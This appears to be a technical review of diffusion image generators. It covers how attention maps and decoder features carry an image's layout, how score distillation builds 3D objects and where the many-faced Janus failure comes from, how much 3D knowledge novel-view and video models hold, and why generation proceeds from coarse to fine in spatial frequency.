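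The generator's gains from DINOv2 seem to have little to do with recognising objects. In *What matters for Representation Alignment*, Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with 27 encoders in place of DINOv2. The quality of the resulting generator correlated only weakly with the encoder's accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures (0.26 in absolute value), but strongly with its spatial structure (about 0.85 to 0.89), which is roughly how much more alike nearby patches are than distant ones. A small encoder from SAM2, a segmentation network, classified only 24% of ImageNet pictures correctly but produced a better generator than an encoder that classified 83% correctly.

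Directly changing an encoder's features gives stronger evidence than correlations across encoders, which could reflect some other difference between them. Singh and colleagues mixed DINOv2's summary of the whole image into every patch feature. Classification accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, but the FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4. Even SIFT and HOG, hand-designed descriptors of local edges that predate deep learning in vision, gave some benefit. The generator apparently benefits most from information about which patches belong together, which is closer to layout than to object identity. *Beyond Point-Wise Matching* (2026) built on this by aligning the structure of the features as well as the individual patches, and reached an FID of 7.17 in the same 400,000 steps.

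## How attention maps and decoder features carry an image's layout

The patch groupings that seemed to help Singh and colleagues' generators are a large part of an image's layout, or which things occupy which regions. Replacing a dog with a cat of exactly the same outline changes the animal's identity but not the layout. Replacing a real dog with a poster of a dog on the wall behind it changes the depth but keeps the regions the same. Researchers use "layout" loosely, sometimes for the rough placement of objects and sometimes also for their exact outlines and poses.

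### A map for positions and a map for words

Take an image with only four positions, where 1 and 2 show a dog and 3 and 4 show grass. Suppose the score that enters the softmax is 2 when a query and a key concern the same thing, and 0 otherwise. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, position 1 gives positions 1 and 2 a weight of $7.39/(7.39+7.39+1+1) = 0.44$ each, and positions 3 and 4 a weight of 0.06 each. The same sum over the two words "dog" and "grass" gives 0.88 and 0.12. The full maps are

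$$A_{\text{self}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.44 & 0.44 & 0.06 & 0.06 \\ 0.44 & 0.44 & 0.06 & 0.06 \\ 0.06 & 0.06 & 0.44 & 0.44 \\ 0.06 & 0.06 & 0.44 & 0.44 \end{bmatrix} \qquad A_{\text{cross}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.88 & 0.12 \\ 0.88 & 0.12 \\ 0.12 & 0.88 \\ 0.12 & 0.88 \end{bmatrix}$$

with one row per position. The self-attention map records that positions 1 and 2 go together, but not that they show a dog. Each column of the cross-attention map is a heat map for one word.

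The cross-attention layer's output at position 1 is $0.88\,v_{\text{dog}} + 0.12\,v_{\text{grass}}$, where $v$ is a word's value vector. If the weights stay fixed and $v_{\text{cat}}$ replaces $v_{\text{dog}}$, the positions where the dog was receive information about a cat.

### Keeping the map and changing the word

In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) edited images made by Google's Imagen. They ran the old and new prompts side by side from the same starting noise, and at each step replaced the new run's cross-attention maps with the old run's. They did this only in the model that makes the initial 64×64 picture, because that stage settles most of the composition.

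When the prompt changed from "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" and the original image's attention maps were copied over, the cake kept its shape and the lemons beside it became pumpkins. Without the copied maps, the same starting noise gave an unrelated arrangement. Copying only the map for the word "butterfly" preserved the butterfly while everything around it changed.

Copying the attention maps at every step could be too restrictive. Changing "bicycle" to "car" in the prompt, for example, still produced a bicycle. Stopping the copying partway kept the composition but let the new object take its own shape. The evidence is a set of example pictures, without a success rate, and Hertz and colleagues note that the method can't move an existing object.

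### Copying decoder features and self-attention

Cross-attention maps preserve layout only roughly. Tumanyan, Geyer and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Features for Text-Driven Image-to-Image Translation*, found that Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses these maps, could change the number of ducks in a picture. Their own method copies decoder activations and self-attention maps instead, and nothing from the cross-attention layers. It applies DDIM inversion to a guidance image, then runs Stable Diffusion 1.4 twice from the resulting noise, once to regenerate the image and once with a new prompt. The second run receives the first run's activations at decoder layer 4 for the first 40 of the 50 steps, and its self-attention maps from all decoder layers for the first 25.

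Tumanyan and colleagues chose layer 4 after comparing 20 pictures of humanlike figures in different styles. The coarsest decoder layer showed little more than a blob where the figure stood. At layer 4, each body part, such as the legs, head or torso, had similar activations in every picture, even though the figures looked very different. Deeper layers increasingly captured texture.

Other combinations failed. Copying the activations of layer 4 alone didn't preserve the structure well enough. Copying those of layers 4 to 11 preserved it better but also copied the colours of a red T-shirt and blue jeans. Self-attention maps alone produced a misaligned structure, which might be expected, since they record which positions belong together but not what those positions show.

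| What the second run receives | Structure distance, real images | Structure distance, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 and self-attention | 0.058 | 0.048 |
| Self-attention only | 0.090 | 0.084 |
| Layer 4 only | 0.097 | 0.090 |

The distance measures how much the two pictures differ in which of their patches resemble each other, according to DINO's features, so lower is better. Self-attention maps record something similar, so the measure may overstate how well the method works. Still, dropping the layer 4 activations, which aren't similarity maps, also raises the distance a lot.

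### Do cross-attention maps hold only layout?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing* that copying cross-attention maps is unnecessary and sometimes harmful. They trained small nonlinear classifiers to tell from an attention map which of ten animals or ten colours the prompt had named. On average across layers, the classifiers recognised "sheep" from 98% of cross-attention maps and "orange" from 93%, compared with 44% and 0% for self-attention maps.

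Copied cross-attention maps could therefore carry over the old object's identity. When Liu and colleagues copied these maps at all layers, a dog didn't fully turn into a rabbit and a black car didn't turn coral. Copying the self-attention maps at all layers also blocked the edit, but copying them only at layers 4 to 14 kept most of the structure and let the edit succeed.

The animal result is weaker than it looks because a sheep and a tiger have different outlines, so the classifier could tell them apart even if the map held only layout. Outlines can't explain the colour result, but the classifier may have recognised the word, since the weights in a cross-attention map depend on the word's key as well as on the image.

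In *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image*, Yiflach, Atzmon and Chechik (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another from their cross-attention maps. When they inverted a picture of a dog to the left of a cat using a prompt that said "above", the classifier predicted "above". It was using traces of the prompt's wording in the maps instead of the arrangement in the picture. They fixed this by also training on maps from deliberately wrong prompts, labelled with the true arrangement.

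### Segmenting images with attention alone

If attention maps carry layout, they should mark out objects without further training. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) enlarged each word's cross-attention maps to image size and summed them over all heads, layers and steps. They marked every pixel whose total reached a set fraction of the maximum. To test the maps, they generated 100 images from ordinary captions and 100 from captions with the nouns shuffled into odd combinations, and outlined the named objects by hand.

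With the fraction set at 0.4, DAAM's mean intersection over union was 60.7 on the ordinary images and 58.3 on the odd ones. A baseline that marks the whole picture scored 21.1 and 19.3. STEGO, a segmenter trained without labels, scored 53.6 and 54.5, but DAAM had the advantage of using the prompt. CLIPSeg, which also receives the words but was trained on segmentation labels, scored 71.6 and 70.9.

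The map for an adjective extends far beyond the object the adjective describes. When Tang, Liu and colleagues held the layout fixed and changed only an adjective, the whole picture changed. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) refines the method by selecting relevant attention heads instead of averaging them all.

*Diffuse, Attend, and Segment* (Tian, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces DiffSeg, which segments images without using words. It passes a photograph through Stable Diffusion 1.4 once with an empty prompt and collects the maps from all 16 self-attention layers. The maps for two positions on the same object tend to look alike, so DiffSeg starts with the maps for a 16×16 grid of positions and repeatedly merges those that differ by less than a threshold. It then assigns each pixel to the merged map with the highest value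 at that pixel.

On COCO-Stuff-27, a set of everyday photographs, DiffSeg scored 43.6, compared with 26.3 for ReCo, the best earlier method that needed no training on the target images. On street scenes, which have many small objects, DiffSeg scored only 21.2. The scoring matches each region to the true label that fits it best, so it tests how well a method groups parts of an image, not whether it can name them. The same merging procedure scored 39.1 on COCO-Stuff-27 with DINO's attention maps, even though DINO had a smaller map and less training data, so most of this grouping ability doesn't require a generator.

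### Diffusion transformers

Diffusion transformers have no counterpart to the decoder layer that Plug-and-Play copies. FLUX, for example, keeps 1,024 image tokens of the same size through its 19 dual-stream and 38 single-stream blocks, as *MMDiff* (2026) describes.

Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, split the attention matrix that text and image tokens share into four parts. In Stable Diffusion 3, a 1024×1024 picture gives 4,096 image tokens and the prompt gives 333 text tokens. The 4,096×4,096 part in which image positions attend to each other behaves like a U-Net's self-attention, and its main components follow the spatial layout. The part in which image positions attend to words behaves like cross-attention. (Labels differ here: Shin and colleagues call this part "T2I", while other researchers call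 it "I2T".)

Shin and colleagues also carried an image's composition from one run to another by copying the image tokens' queries and keys during the first 20% of steps. Copying the whole attention matrix was less reliable because it also overwrote how the new prompt's words attended to each other.

There is less agreement about which blocks matter, partly because researchers have tested different things. *Seg4Diff* (2025) looked for the blocks that tie words to regions, and in Stable Diffusion 3 the ninth block did this best. Blurring the image-to-word attention in blocks like this produced pictures that didn't match the prompt, while blurring it in others changed little. With the true object names as its prompt, the ninth block alone scored 62.0 on COCO-Object, compared with 57.3 for iSeg, a method that refines the attention maps of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The same approach scored 50.6 with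 FLUX.

*FreeFlux* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead tested which blocks of FLUX depend on position. FLUX adds position codes to the image queries and keys in every block. Wei and colleagues removed or shifted the keys' codes in one block at a time and measured how much 250 generated pictures changed. Block 2 was the most sensitive and block 0 the least, with no simple trend across the 57 blocks. But removing the codes in block 2 badly damaged the pictures, and shifting them produced stripes. The test therefore shows that block 2 depends on position information, but not that it sets the layout.

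*Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that attention between text and image dominates the single-stream blocks in early generation steps, and that attention among image positions gradually overtakes it as structure emerges. This is consistent with text helping to place things first and attention among image positions then maintaining the layout, though attention weights alone don't show cause.

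### Does a transplanted map show where layout is decided?

Copying attention maps from one run into another over successive steps can impose the first image's layout on the second, even if the model normally decides layout elsewhere. In an ordinary run, the model computes each map from the current noisy image and the prompt. The noisy image may already hold a rough layout by then, and the map may partly reflect it.

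There is decent evidence that the noisy image carries layout. Shin and colleagues used 60 pairs of prompts to compare their method with a cruder one, which ran the old prompt for the first 20% of steps and then switched to the new prompt without copying anything. The table gives their results for FLUX.1-dev. LPIPS measures how visibly the result differs from the original picture, and the CLIP score measures how well it matches the new prompt.

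| Method | LPIPS | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt from the same starting noise | 0.579 | 0.359 |
| Image queries and keys copied for the first 20% | 0.369 | 0.339 |
| Old prompt for the first 20%, then the new one | 0.251 | 0.311 |

Switching prompts preserved even more of the original image than copying queries and keys did. LPIPS also responds to colour and texture, so it doesn't measure layout alone, but the partly denoised image can evidently preserve much of the composition by itself.

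Plug-and-Play also requires both runs to start from the same noise. To find out why, Tumanyan and colleagues combined 10 prompts with 10 starting noises and compared the U-Net's encoder activations at the first step. Changing the noise altered the activations much more than changing the prompt did. The researchers suggest that when the noise differs, the copied decoder features no longer match the features coming from the encoder.

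A clear early attention map also does not guarantee that an object will appear. When Wei and colleagues tried to add an object to a picture in FLUX while copying keys and values from the original, attention for the new object's word first gathered on a sensible region, then shrank and scattered. In some cases the object never appeared.

The maps are still relevant despite this objection. Hertz and colleagues got unrelated arrangements from the same starting noise when they changed one word of the prompt, so the noise alone doesn't determine the composition. In these models, the prompt affects the image largely through attention. Each map also affects the next noisy image, which affects the next map, so there may be no single place where the layout is decided. Chen and colleagues' salient-object interventions are better evidence of control in one respect, because their target positions were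 random shifts and didn't come from a finished run.

Yiflach and colleagues also steered generation toward requested arrangements. During the first half of generation, they adjusted the noisy image until their corrected classifier detected the requested arrangement in the cross-attention maps. On a standard test of whether objects appear in the right relative positions, this raised accuracy from 20% to 61% for FLUX.1-dev and from 7% to 54% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. In Ding's attempt to turn the camera, a similar adjustment changed the readout but not the viewpoint. In Yiflach and colleagues' experiments, the objects usually ended up where the maps indicated, but because the adjustment acted on the noisy image, this can't show that the maps themselves determined the layout.

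## Testing 3D knowledge by optimising objects and generating new views

Yiflach and colleagues used gradients to adjust a noisy picture. Score distillation uses them to adjust a 3D object until pictures of it match what a frozen image model would generate. It makes solid-looking objects with models trained only on flat pictures, which seems to be evidence that those models have learned about 3D shape. Another test is to give a model one photograph of an object and have it generate a picture of the object from a different side.

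### Score distillation, step by step

*DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) represented the object as a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small network that takes a point in space and returns its opacity and colour. To render an image, the program sends a ray through each pixel, queries the network at points along the ray and blends the colours, so that opaque points hide what is behind them. The calculation is differentiable, which means one can work out how each pixel would change if a parameter of the NeRF changed.

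The NeRF starts with random weights for each prompt. One round of optimisation goes like this:

1. Pick a random camera position around the object and a random light.
2. Render a 64×64 picture $x$ from that position.
3. Add view words to the prompt. These are "overhead view" if the camera is more than 60° up, and otherwise a weighted mixture of "front view", "side view" and "back view".
4. Pick a random noise level, mix noise $\varepsilon$ into the picture, and have Google's Imagen estimate the noise.
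5. Subtract the noise that was really added from the estimate, and pass the difference back through the renderer to update the NeRF.

Poole and colleagues ran 15,000 rounds per object, which took about an hour and a half. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\left[\, w(t)\,\big(\hat\varepsilon(x_t, y, t) - \varepsilon\big)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\,\right]$$

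where $\theta$ is the NeRF's parameters, $y$ is the prompt with its view words, $\hat\varepsilon$ is the noise estimate after classifier-free guidance, and $w(t)$ sets how much each noise level counts. The last factor is the renderer's Jacobian, the table of how each pixel depends on each parameter. The bracketed mismatch has a simple meaning. Substituting $x_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t\varepsilon$ into the formula for the clean-image estimate gives

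$$\hat\varepsilon - \varepsilon = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\,(x - \hat{x}_0)$$

so a step against the gradient moves the rendering towards the image model's own clean-image estimate. If the rendered dog has no hind legs and the estimate contains faint ones, the NeRF becomes a little more opaque where the legs should be.

Differentiating the ordinary training loss would add another factor to the product, $\partial\hat\varepsilon/\partial x_t$, which describes how the noise estimate changes with the noisy picture. Computing this factor, the U-Net Jacobian, requires backpropagating through the whole image model, and the result is numerically badly behaved at low noise. Poole and colleagues found that minimising the full loss didn't produce realistic pictures, even when the parameters were simply pixels, but that dropping the factor worked. They also showed that the shortened expression is the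 exact gradient of a weighted Kullback–Leibler divergence between noisy versions of the rendering and the image model's distribution of noisy pictures.

In Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2022), *Score Jacobian Chaining*, a parallel derivation has no factor to drop. It assumes that the probability of a 3D object is proportional to the average probability of its renderings. Taking a lower bound on the logarithm and applying the chain rule gives

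$$\nabla_\theta \log \tilde{p}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,\nabla_{x_\pi} \log p(x_\pi)\,\frac{\partial x_\pi}{\partial \theta}\,\right]$$

where $x_\pi$ is the rendering from camera $\pi$. The first factor is the score of a flat picture, which the diffusion model supplies, and the second is again the renderer's Jacobian. The derivation also explains why noise has to be added to a clean rendering. When Yeh and colleagues gave a face model a clean picture of an orange blob, the resulting update pushed the picture further from looking like a face. With noise added first, the model blended the blob into a face.

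### What a successful object shows

The finished peacock looks right from every side, although the NeRF began as a random haze with no object in it and the image model trained only on flat pictures. The argument for 3D knowledge is that the image model must therefore have contained a 3D peacock.

The premises are mostly true, but the conclusion is too strong, because the NeRF keeps the views consistent. It renders every view from a single field of opacity and colour, so a leg that appears in the front view has a definite position in the side view too. The image model receives one picture at a time and keeps no record of the others.

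Poole and colleagues provide a simpler example of this. They used score distillation to make a tree frog wearing a sweater, with an image generator restricted to pictures in which one half mirrors the other. The generator could only produce symmetrical pictures, so the frog's symmetry isn't evidence about Imagen. Similarly, score distillation might work just as well if Imagen were replaced with three unconnected networks, one trained on front views, one on side views and one on back views, although none of them would represent a whole animal.

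Several other parts of the method favour solid shapes. Poole and colleagues sometimes rendered the object without colour, because otherwise the optimisation could produce a flat surface with a squirrel painted on it. They also penalised unnecessary opacity and confined the object to a sphere. Yeh and colleagues, who stored their object in a 3D grid, had to penalise faint density spread throughout the grid, which could produce a plausible picture from one camera without forming a coherent shape.

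Still, these aids can't account for the shapes on their own. Poole and colleagues measured how often CLIP could pick out the right caption from a colourless rendering. The rate was 58.5% for DreamFusion but close to chance for Dream Fields, an earlier method guided by CLIP instead of a diffusion model. They had reimplemented Dream Fields with the same 3D representation as DreamFusion. Imagen evidently contributed a lot of information about what shaded surfaces look like from different directions. It could have that information about many views of an object without having one representation that links them.

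### Objects with too many faces

Score distillation often produces errors such as a dog with a second face where the back of its head should be. Researchers call this the Janus problem, after the two-faced Roman god. In an ablation by Poole and colleagues, leaving the words that describe the viewing direction out of the prompt gave a many-faced bulldog. The object was wrong, but each picture of it was good, and this simplest version of the method scored highest when CLIP matched captions to unshaded colour renderings.

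A calculation with only two cameras shows how this can happen. Suppose one camera is in front of a dog and the other is behind it, and the image model assigns the dog's face four times the probability of the back of its head. Yeh and colleagues' objective adds up log-probabilities, so a normal dog gets $\log 4 + \log 1 \approx 1.4$, while a dog with two faces gets $2\log 4 \approx 2.8$. With more cameras, the side views of a two-faced dog would look odd and lower its total, but not necessarily below the normal dog's.

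The view words should prevent this by making the back of the head the more probable picture for the rear camera, but they often don't, for at least three reasons.

Front views are very common in the training data. When Liu, Wu and colleagues prompted DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2 with "a chair" in *Zero-1-to-3* (2023), most of the chairs faced forwards. *Debiasing Scores and Prompts of 2D Diffusion for View-consistent Text-to-3D Generation* (2023) argues that this bias causes harm early, while the renderings are still too noisy to show which side is which.

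The view words are also a weak control. Fei, Parameshwara and colleagues (2024), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D*, found that most Stable Diffusion pictures for "a corgi, front view" showed a corgi looking at the camera, but that view words sometimes failed. The rest of the prompt can also conflict with them, as when it asks for a smiling dog seen from behind, where a smile would be hardly visible.

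The third reason is the optimisation, which seeks the most probable picture (the mode) instead of drawing a typical sample. Yeh and colleagues found that, on flat images, this could make a face model produce average faces and a bedroom model produce a blur. *Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation* (2024) argues that existing methods push each view separately towards its most probable picture, which often shows the front of the object. Its method reduces the extra faces by rewarding variety among the views. To the extent that this explanation is right, a dog with many faces results from the sampling method and reveals little about what the image model represents.

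Fei and colleagues counted the failures by hand on 100 prompts, half about animals and half about objects. The count included subtler errors, such as a corgi with three ears.

| Method | How it differs from plain score distillation | Objects with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| DreamFusion (reimplemented) | – | 69% |
| DreamFusion with Perp-Neg | Enforces the view words more strongly | 64% |
| ProlificDreamer | Seeks a range of objects instead of one | 78% |
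| GSGEN | Also uses Point-E, a generator trained on 3D data | 66% |
| GaussianDreamer | Starts from a shape made by Shap-E, another 3D generator | 46% |
| MVDream | Denoises several views together | 0% |
| Fei and colleagues, first stage | Uses MVDream as the guide | 1% |
| Fei and colleagues, both stages | Adds Stable Diffusion as a second guide | 6% |

Strengthening the view words lowered the share of malformed objects only from 69% to 64%, which could be chance with one object per prompt. Starting from a 3D shape helped more but still left nearly half of the objects malformed. The problem disappeared with MVDream, a version of Stable Diffusion whose attention layers connect several views of the same object. MVDream also receives exact camera positions and was trained partly on renderings of 3D models, so the comparison can't show which of these changes removed the problem. All three changes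 give the model information that ordinary score distillation takes from the NeRF or from vague view words.

The last two rows are a more direct test, though a small one. Fei and colleagues made an object with MVDream, then refined it with Stable Diffusion as well to make it more realistic. The objects were almost always well-formed before refinement, but five more of the 100 came out wrong after it. Apparently, a model that assesses one view at a time can damage an already consistent object.

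*Text-to-3D Shape Generation* (2024), a survey, concludes that remedies such as negative prompts reduce the problem without removing the image model's underlying bias. *Improving Viewpoint Consistency in 3D Generation via Structure Feature and CLIP Guidance* (2024) reports progress from controlling the cross-attention maps, but its method still performs poorly on very rare kinds of object.

### Asking for another side of a photographed object

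Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion to produce new views directly, without a NeRF. Their model, Zero-1-to-3, takes a picture of an object and a change of camera position, and generates the object as seen from the new position. The model stacks the picture's code with the noisy code to preserve detail, and receives a CLIP summary of the picture through cross-attention, along with four numbers that describe the camera's movement.

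The training pictures came from Objaverse, a collection of more than 800,000 3D models made by artists. Liu and colleagues rendered each object from 12 random positions, producing about 10 million pictures, and fine-tuned the diffusion model on them for seven days on eight A100 GPUs. They tested it on scans of household objects and on computer-generated scenes with 20 random objects each. In the table, a higher PSNR and a lower LPIPS are better.

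| Method | Household objects: PSNR | LPIPS | Cluttered scenes: PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-1-to-3 | 18.4 | 0.088 | 10.4 | 0.323 |
| DietNeRF | 8.9 | 0.412 | 7.1 | 0.507 |
| Score Jacobian Chaining, given a picture | 6.6 | 0.484 | 8.0 | 0.545 |
| Image Variations | 5.9 | 0.545 | 6.6 | 0.564 |

Zero-1-to-3 leads by a very wide margin on single objects and by much less in cluttered scenes. It was fine-tuned from Image Variations, a version of Stable Diffusion that takes a picture as its prompt. Image Variations has no camera control, so its low score shows only that the fine-tuning was necessary.

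### Does fine-tuning release 3D knowledge or teach it?

Liu and colleagues conclude that large diffusion models have learned "rich 3D priors" from flat images, and that fine-tuning adds a way to control them. Their best evidence is that the fine-tuned model works on images unlike the renderings it was trained on, including impressionist paintings. But they say the original model doesn't explicitly encode which parts of one view correspond to which parts of another. Learning those correspondences is a large part of the task, and a model can learn a lot about them from 10 million renderings.

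The length of training doesn't show whether it taught Zero-1-to-3 about 3D or unlocked knowledge the model already had. According to *Efficient-3DiM* (2023), the released model took 105,000 training steps, and the same recipe did poorly after 20,000. That looks more like learning than unlocking, but part of the slowness came from the recipe. Changes to it, including the use of DINO features, lowered LPIPS at 20,000 steps from 0.236 to 0.171.

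If the knowledge is already there, we should be able to use it without changing any weights. *Viewpoint Textual Inversion* (2023) keeps Stable Diffusion frozen and learns artificial words that stand for camera positions. On a standard set of photographed objects, its new views had the best LPIPS of the methods compared (0.378, against 0.421 for the next best), and it did not need a large multi-view dataset. Its PSNR was only 10.9, against 16.5 for the best method, or about 3.6 times the squared error. Some of that gap is unfair to a diffusion model, because PSNR favours blurry averages over sharp guesses. But realistic pictures with only a roughly correct viewpoint would also produce a low PSNR. These results are the best evidence here that the model already has some knowledge of viewpoint, and they contrast with Ding's failure to turn the camera by editing PixArt-α's activations.

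Freezing the generator doesn't always test its 3D knowledge, however. In *Novel View Synthesis using DDIM Inversion*, Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025) trained a separate U-Net to convert a partly noised photograph into the rough structure of the target view, then used a frozen diffusion model to finish the picture. The U-Net handles the geometry, so the method's success is mainly evidence that the frozen model can fill in appearance.

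A cleaner test would be to train the same model from random weights on the same data, but Liu and colleagues don't report one. *MultiDiff* (2024) includes such a test for a related model that generates a sequence of views from one photograph. Without pretraining, both picture quality and consistency fell sharply, though that pretraining included video as well as images. Even with pretraining, the model relied heavily on an external depth estimate, which it used to shift the photograph's pixels towards each new view. Removing that input cut a measure of consistency between views from 85.5% to 48.4%, whereas removing only the video pretraining lowered it by 12.7%.

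In *Repurposing Geometric Foundation Models for Multi-view Diffusion*, Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2026) compared models trained from scratch with others fine-tuned from text-to-image weights. Their own method generates the features of Depth Anything 3, a network trained to reconstruct 3D geometry, and decodes them into pictures. They also trained the same architecture from scratch on the ordinary Stable Diffusion autoencoder's code. Every model had to generate new views of a scene from two given views. The rotation errors measure how far the generated views were from the requested camera angle.

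| Model | Starting weights | Homes: PSNR | Homes: rotation error | Unfamiliar scenes: PSNR | Unfamiliar scenes: rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVGenMaster | Text-to-image | 15.2 | 6.4° | 14.2 | 10.9° |
| Matrix3D | Text-to-image | 14.5 | 8.9° | 14.0 | 13.6° |
| CAMEO | Text-to-image | 13.8 | 12.9° | 11.9 | 48.8° |
| Stable Diffusion's code | Random | 15.7 | 8.7° | 13.9 | 35.3° |
| Depth Anything 3 features | Random | 16.4 | 7.1° | 14.5 | 16.0° |

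The model trained from scratch on Stable Diffusion's code performed about as well as the fine-tuned ones on tours of homes, which resembled the training data. Text-to-image pretraining therefore isn't needed to learn to move a camera through a familiar kind of scene.

The unfamiliar scenes mostly centre on a single object. On these, MVGenMaster and Matrix3D follow the camera much better than the model trained from scratch on Stable Diffusion's code. Pretraining may not explain this, because both had also seen object-centred data during fine-tuning, and MVGenMaster receives external depth estimates. CAMEO also started from text-to-image weights but was fine-tuned only on homes, and its rotation error rose to 48.8°. If the starting weights already contained a general understanding of viewpoint, fine-tuning on homes should have brought out more of it. These models differ in many other ways,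 so the comparison is only suggestive.

This evidence suggests to me that pretraining mostly contributes knowledge of what things look like, including sides the photograph doesn't show, while fine-tuning contributes much of the precise link between camera movement and changes in the picture. Training Zero-1-to-3 itself from random weights on the same renderings would show how much each contributes.

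### Video generators

Video can show a model the same scene from a moving camera, which a single image cannot. In *From Image to Video*, Vélez, Polanía and colleagues (2025) trained one architecture to generate either images or videos and compared the resulting features. The video features were better on every kind of task tested, including depth estimation, though the margins varied widely. Because the architecture was the same, this is the fairest comparison between image and video generators.

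On cluttered scenes, probes by Huang and colleagues recovered 3D points more accurately from Wan 2.1-14B than from the specialised network Fast3R. The researchers also tested videos of single objects and measured depth and camera position. The camera score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. V-JEPA learns from video but doesn't generate it.

| Features | Objects: point error | Objects: depth error | Scenes: depth error | Scenes: camera score |
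|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, one frame at a time | 0.559 | 0.209 | 0.534 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA | 0.439 | 0.214 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| CogVideoX | 0.485 | 0.231 | 0.608 | 0.486 |
| Wan 2.1-14B | 0.284 | 0.151 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
| Fast3R | 0.262 | 0.145 | 0.514 | 0.637 |

DINOv2 predicts depth slightly better than V-JEPA and CogVideoX do, so depth within a frame doesn't require learning from video. Learning from video does seem to help with placing points from several frames in one shared space and working out how the camera moved. V-JEPA beats the generator CogVideoX on all of these measures except depth in scenes, where they are about equal, so learning from video may matter more than learning to generate it. But neither DINOv2 nor V-JEPA is an image generator, and the table can't replace the controlled comparison by Vélez and colleagues.

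Size alone doesn't explain Wan's results. Going from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters cut Wan's point error by 23%, but going from 2 to 5 billion raised CogVideoX's by 2%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the larger Wan did better because of its extra training data. Explicit 3D training had mixed effects. Aether, a version of CogVideoX fine-tuned with 3D objectives on mostly large synthetic scenes, had a lower point error than CogVideoX on scenes (1.57 against 1.75) but a slightly higher one on single objects (0.50 against 0.49).

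In every video generator tested, the best features came from the middle layers at fairly low noise, much as in image models. Huang and colleagues trained VGGT, a 3D reconstruction network, on frozen Wan features instead of its usual DINO features. With the same limited data, its point error on objects fell from 0.476 to 0.289. The reference points in all these tests came from an already trained VGGT that had seen every frame, so the errors measure how far the predictions differ from that network's output.

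A video generator can encode a scene's geometry and still fail to keep it fixed in its output. *3D-Belief* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared video models that predict only pixels with a diffusion model that builds an explicit 3D scene and renders it. In simulated homes, object shapes and room layouts drifted in the pixel-only models as the camera moved. When the models filled in views between two known ends of a camera path, the explicit 3D model reached a PSNR of 28.8, against 23.4 for the better of the two pixel-only models. As in DreamFusion, the views were consistent because they were all rendered from the same 3D representation.

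## Coarse-to-fine generation as an order of spatial frequencies

Ho and colleagues saw images form from coarse to fine. Much of this order arises because natural images have most of their power in broad patterns, while the added noise is equally strong in patterns of every size.

### The spectrum of a natural image

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, which are patterns of light and dark stripes. A wave's spatial frequency $f$ is the number of cycles, from light to dark and back, that it completes across the image. A bright sky above dark ground is mostly a wave of about one cycle, while strands of hair need waves of a hundred cycles or more. Adding the waves back together gives exactly the original image.

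The power of a wave is the square of its amplitude. Averaged over directions and over many photographs, power falls with frequency roughly as a power law:

$$P(f) \propto f^{-\beta}$$

with $\beta$ usually near 2. When $\beta = 2$, waves of ten times the frequency have a hundredth of the power. Dieleman, in *Diffusion is spectral autoregression*, fitted an exponent of 2.454 to photographs from Imagenette, a subset of the ImageNet collection. He thinks it came out high because many of the pictures show man-made objects, which tend to have smooth surfaces.

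The noise is white noise, which has no such slope. Its values at different pixels are independent, so its expected power is the same at every frequency.

### Why noise hides detail first

The noise averages to zero and doesn't depend on the image, so their powers add on average. If $\tilde{x}_t(f)$ is the part of the noisy image at frequency $f$, and the noise has power 1 before scaling, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\tilde{x}_t(f)|^2 = \alpha_t^2 P(f) + \sigma_t^2$$

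and the signal-to-noise ratio at that frequency is

$$\mathrm{SNR}_t(f) = \frac{\alpha_t^2 P(f)}{\sigma_t^2}$$

At any given noise level, this ratio is highest for the lowest frequencies, so increasing noise obscures the highest frequencies first and the lowest last.

Take the flow-matching schedule, with an image weight of $1-t$ and a noise weight of $t$, and suppose the image power is $10{,}000/f^2$. Count a wave as visible if its SNR is at least 1. The highest visible frequency is then

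$$f_{\max} = \frac{100\,(1-t)}{t}$$

This is about 1 cycle across the picture at $t=0.99$, about 11 at $t=0.9$, and 100 at $t=0.5$. A picture 512 pixels wide can hold waves of up to 256 cycles, and the finest of these become visible at about $t=0.28$.

Generation goes through the same values in reverse. At $t=0.9$ the noisy image contains almost no information about a wave of 100 cycles, so the compatible clean images include some with a light stripe at a given place and others with a dark one. The clean-image estimate is an average over these images, so the stripes cancel and mostly broad waves remain. As the noise falls, the next band of frequencies rises above it, and the network estimates that band with the lower frequencies already visible in its input.

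*Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin, 2022) was, as far as Dieleman knows, the first work to apply this frequency analysis to diffusion models. Its own model makes the order explicit by blurring images with the heat equation and generating them by reversing the blur. Dieleman later gave the idea its usual name, spectral autoregression, because a diffusion model roughly predicts each band of frequencies from the lower bands, as an autoregressive language model predicts each word from the words before it.

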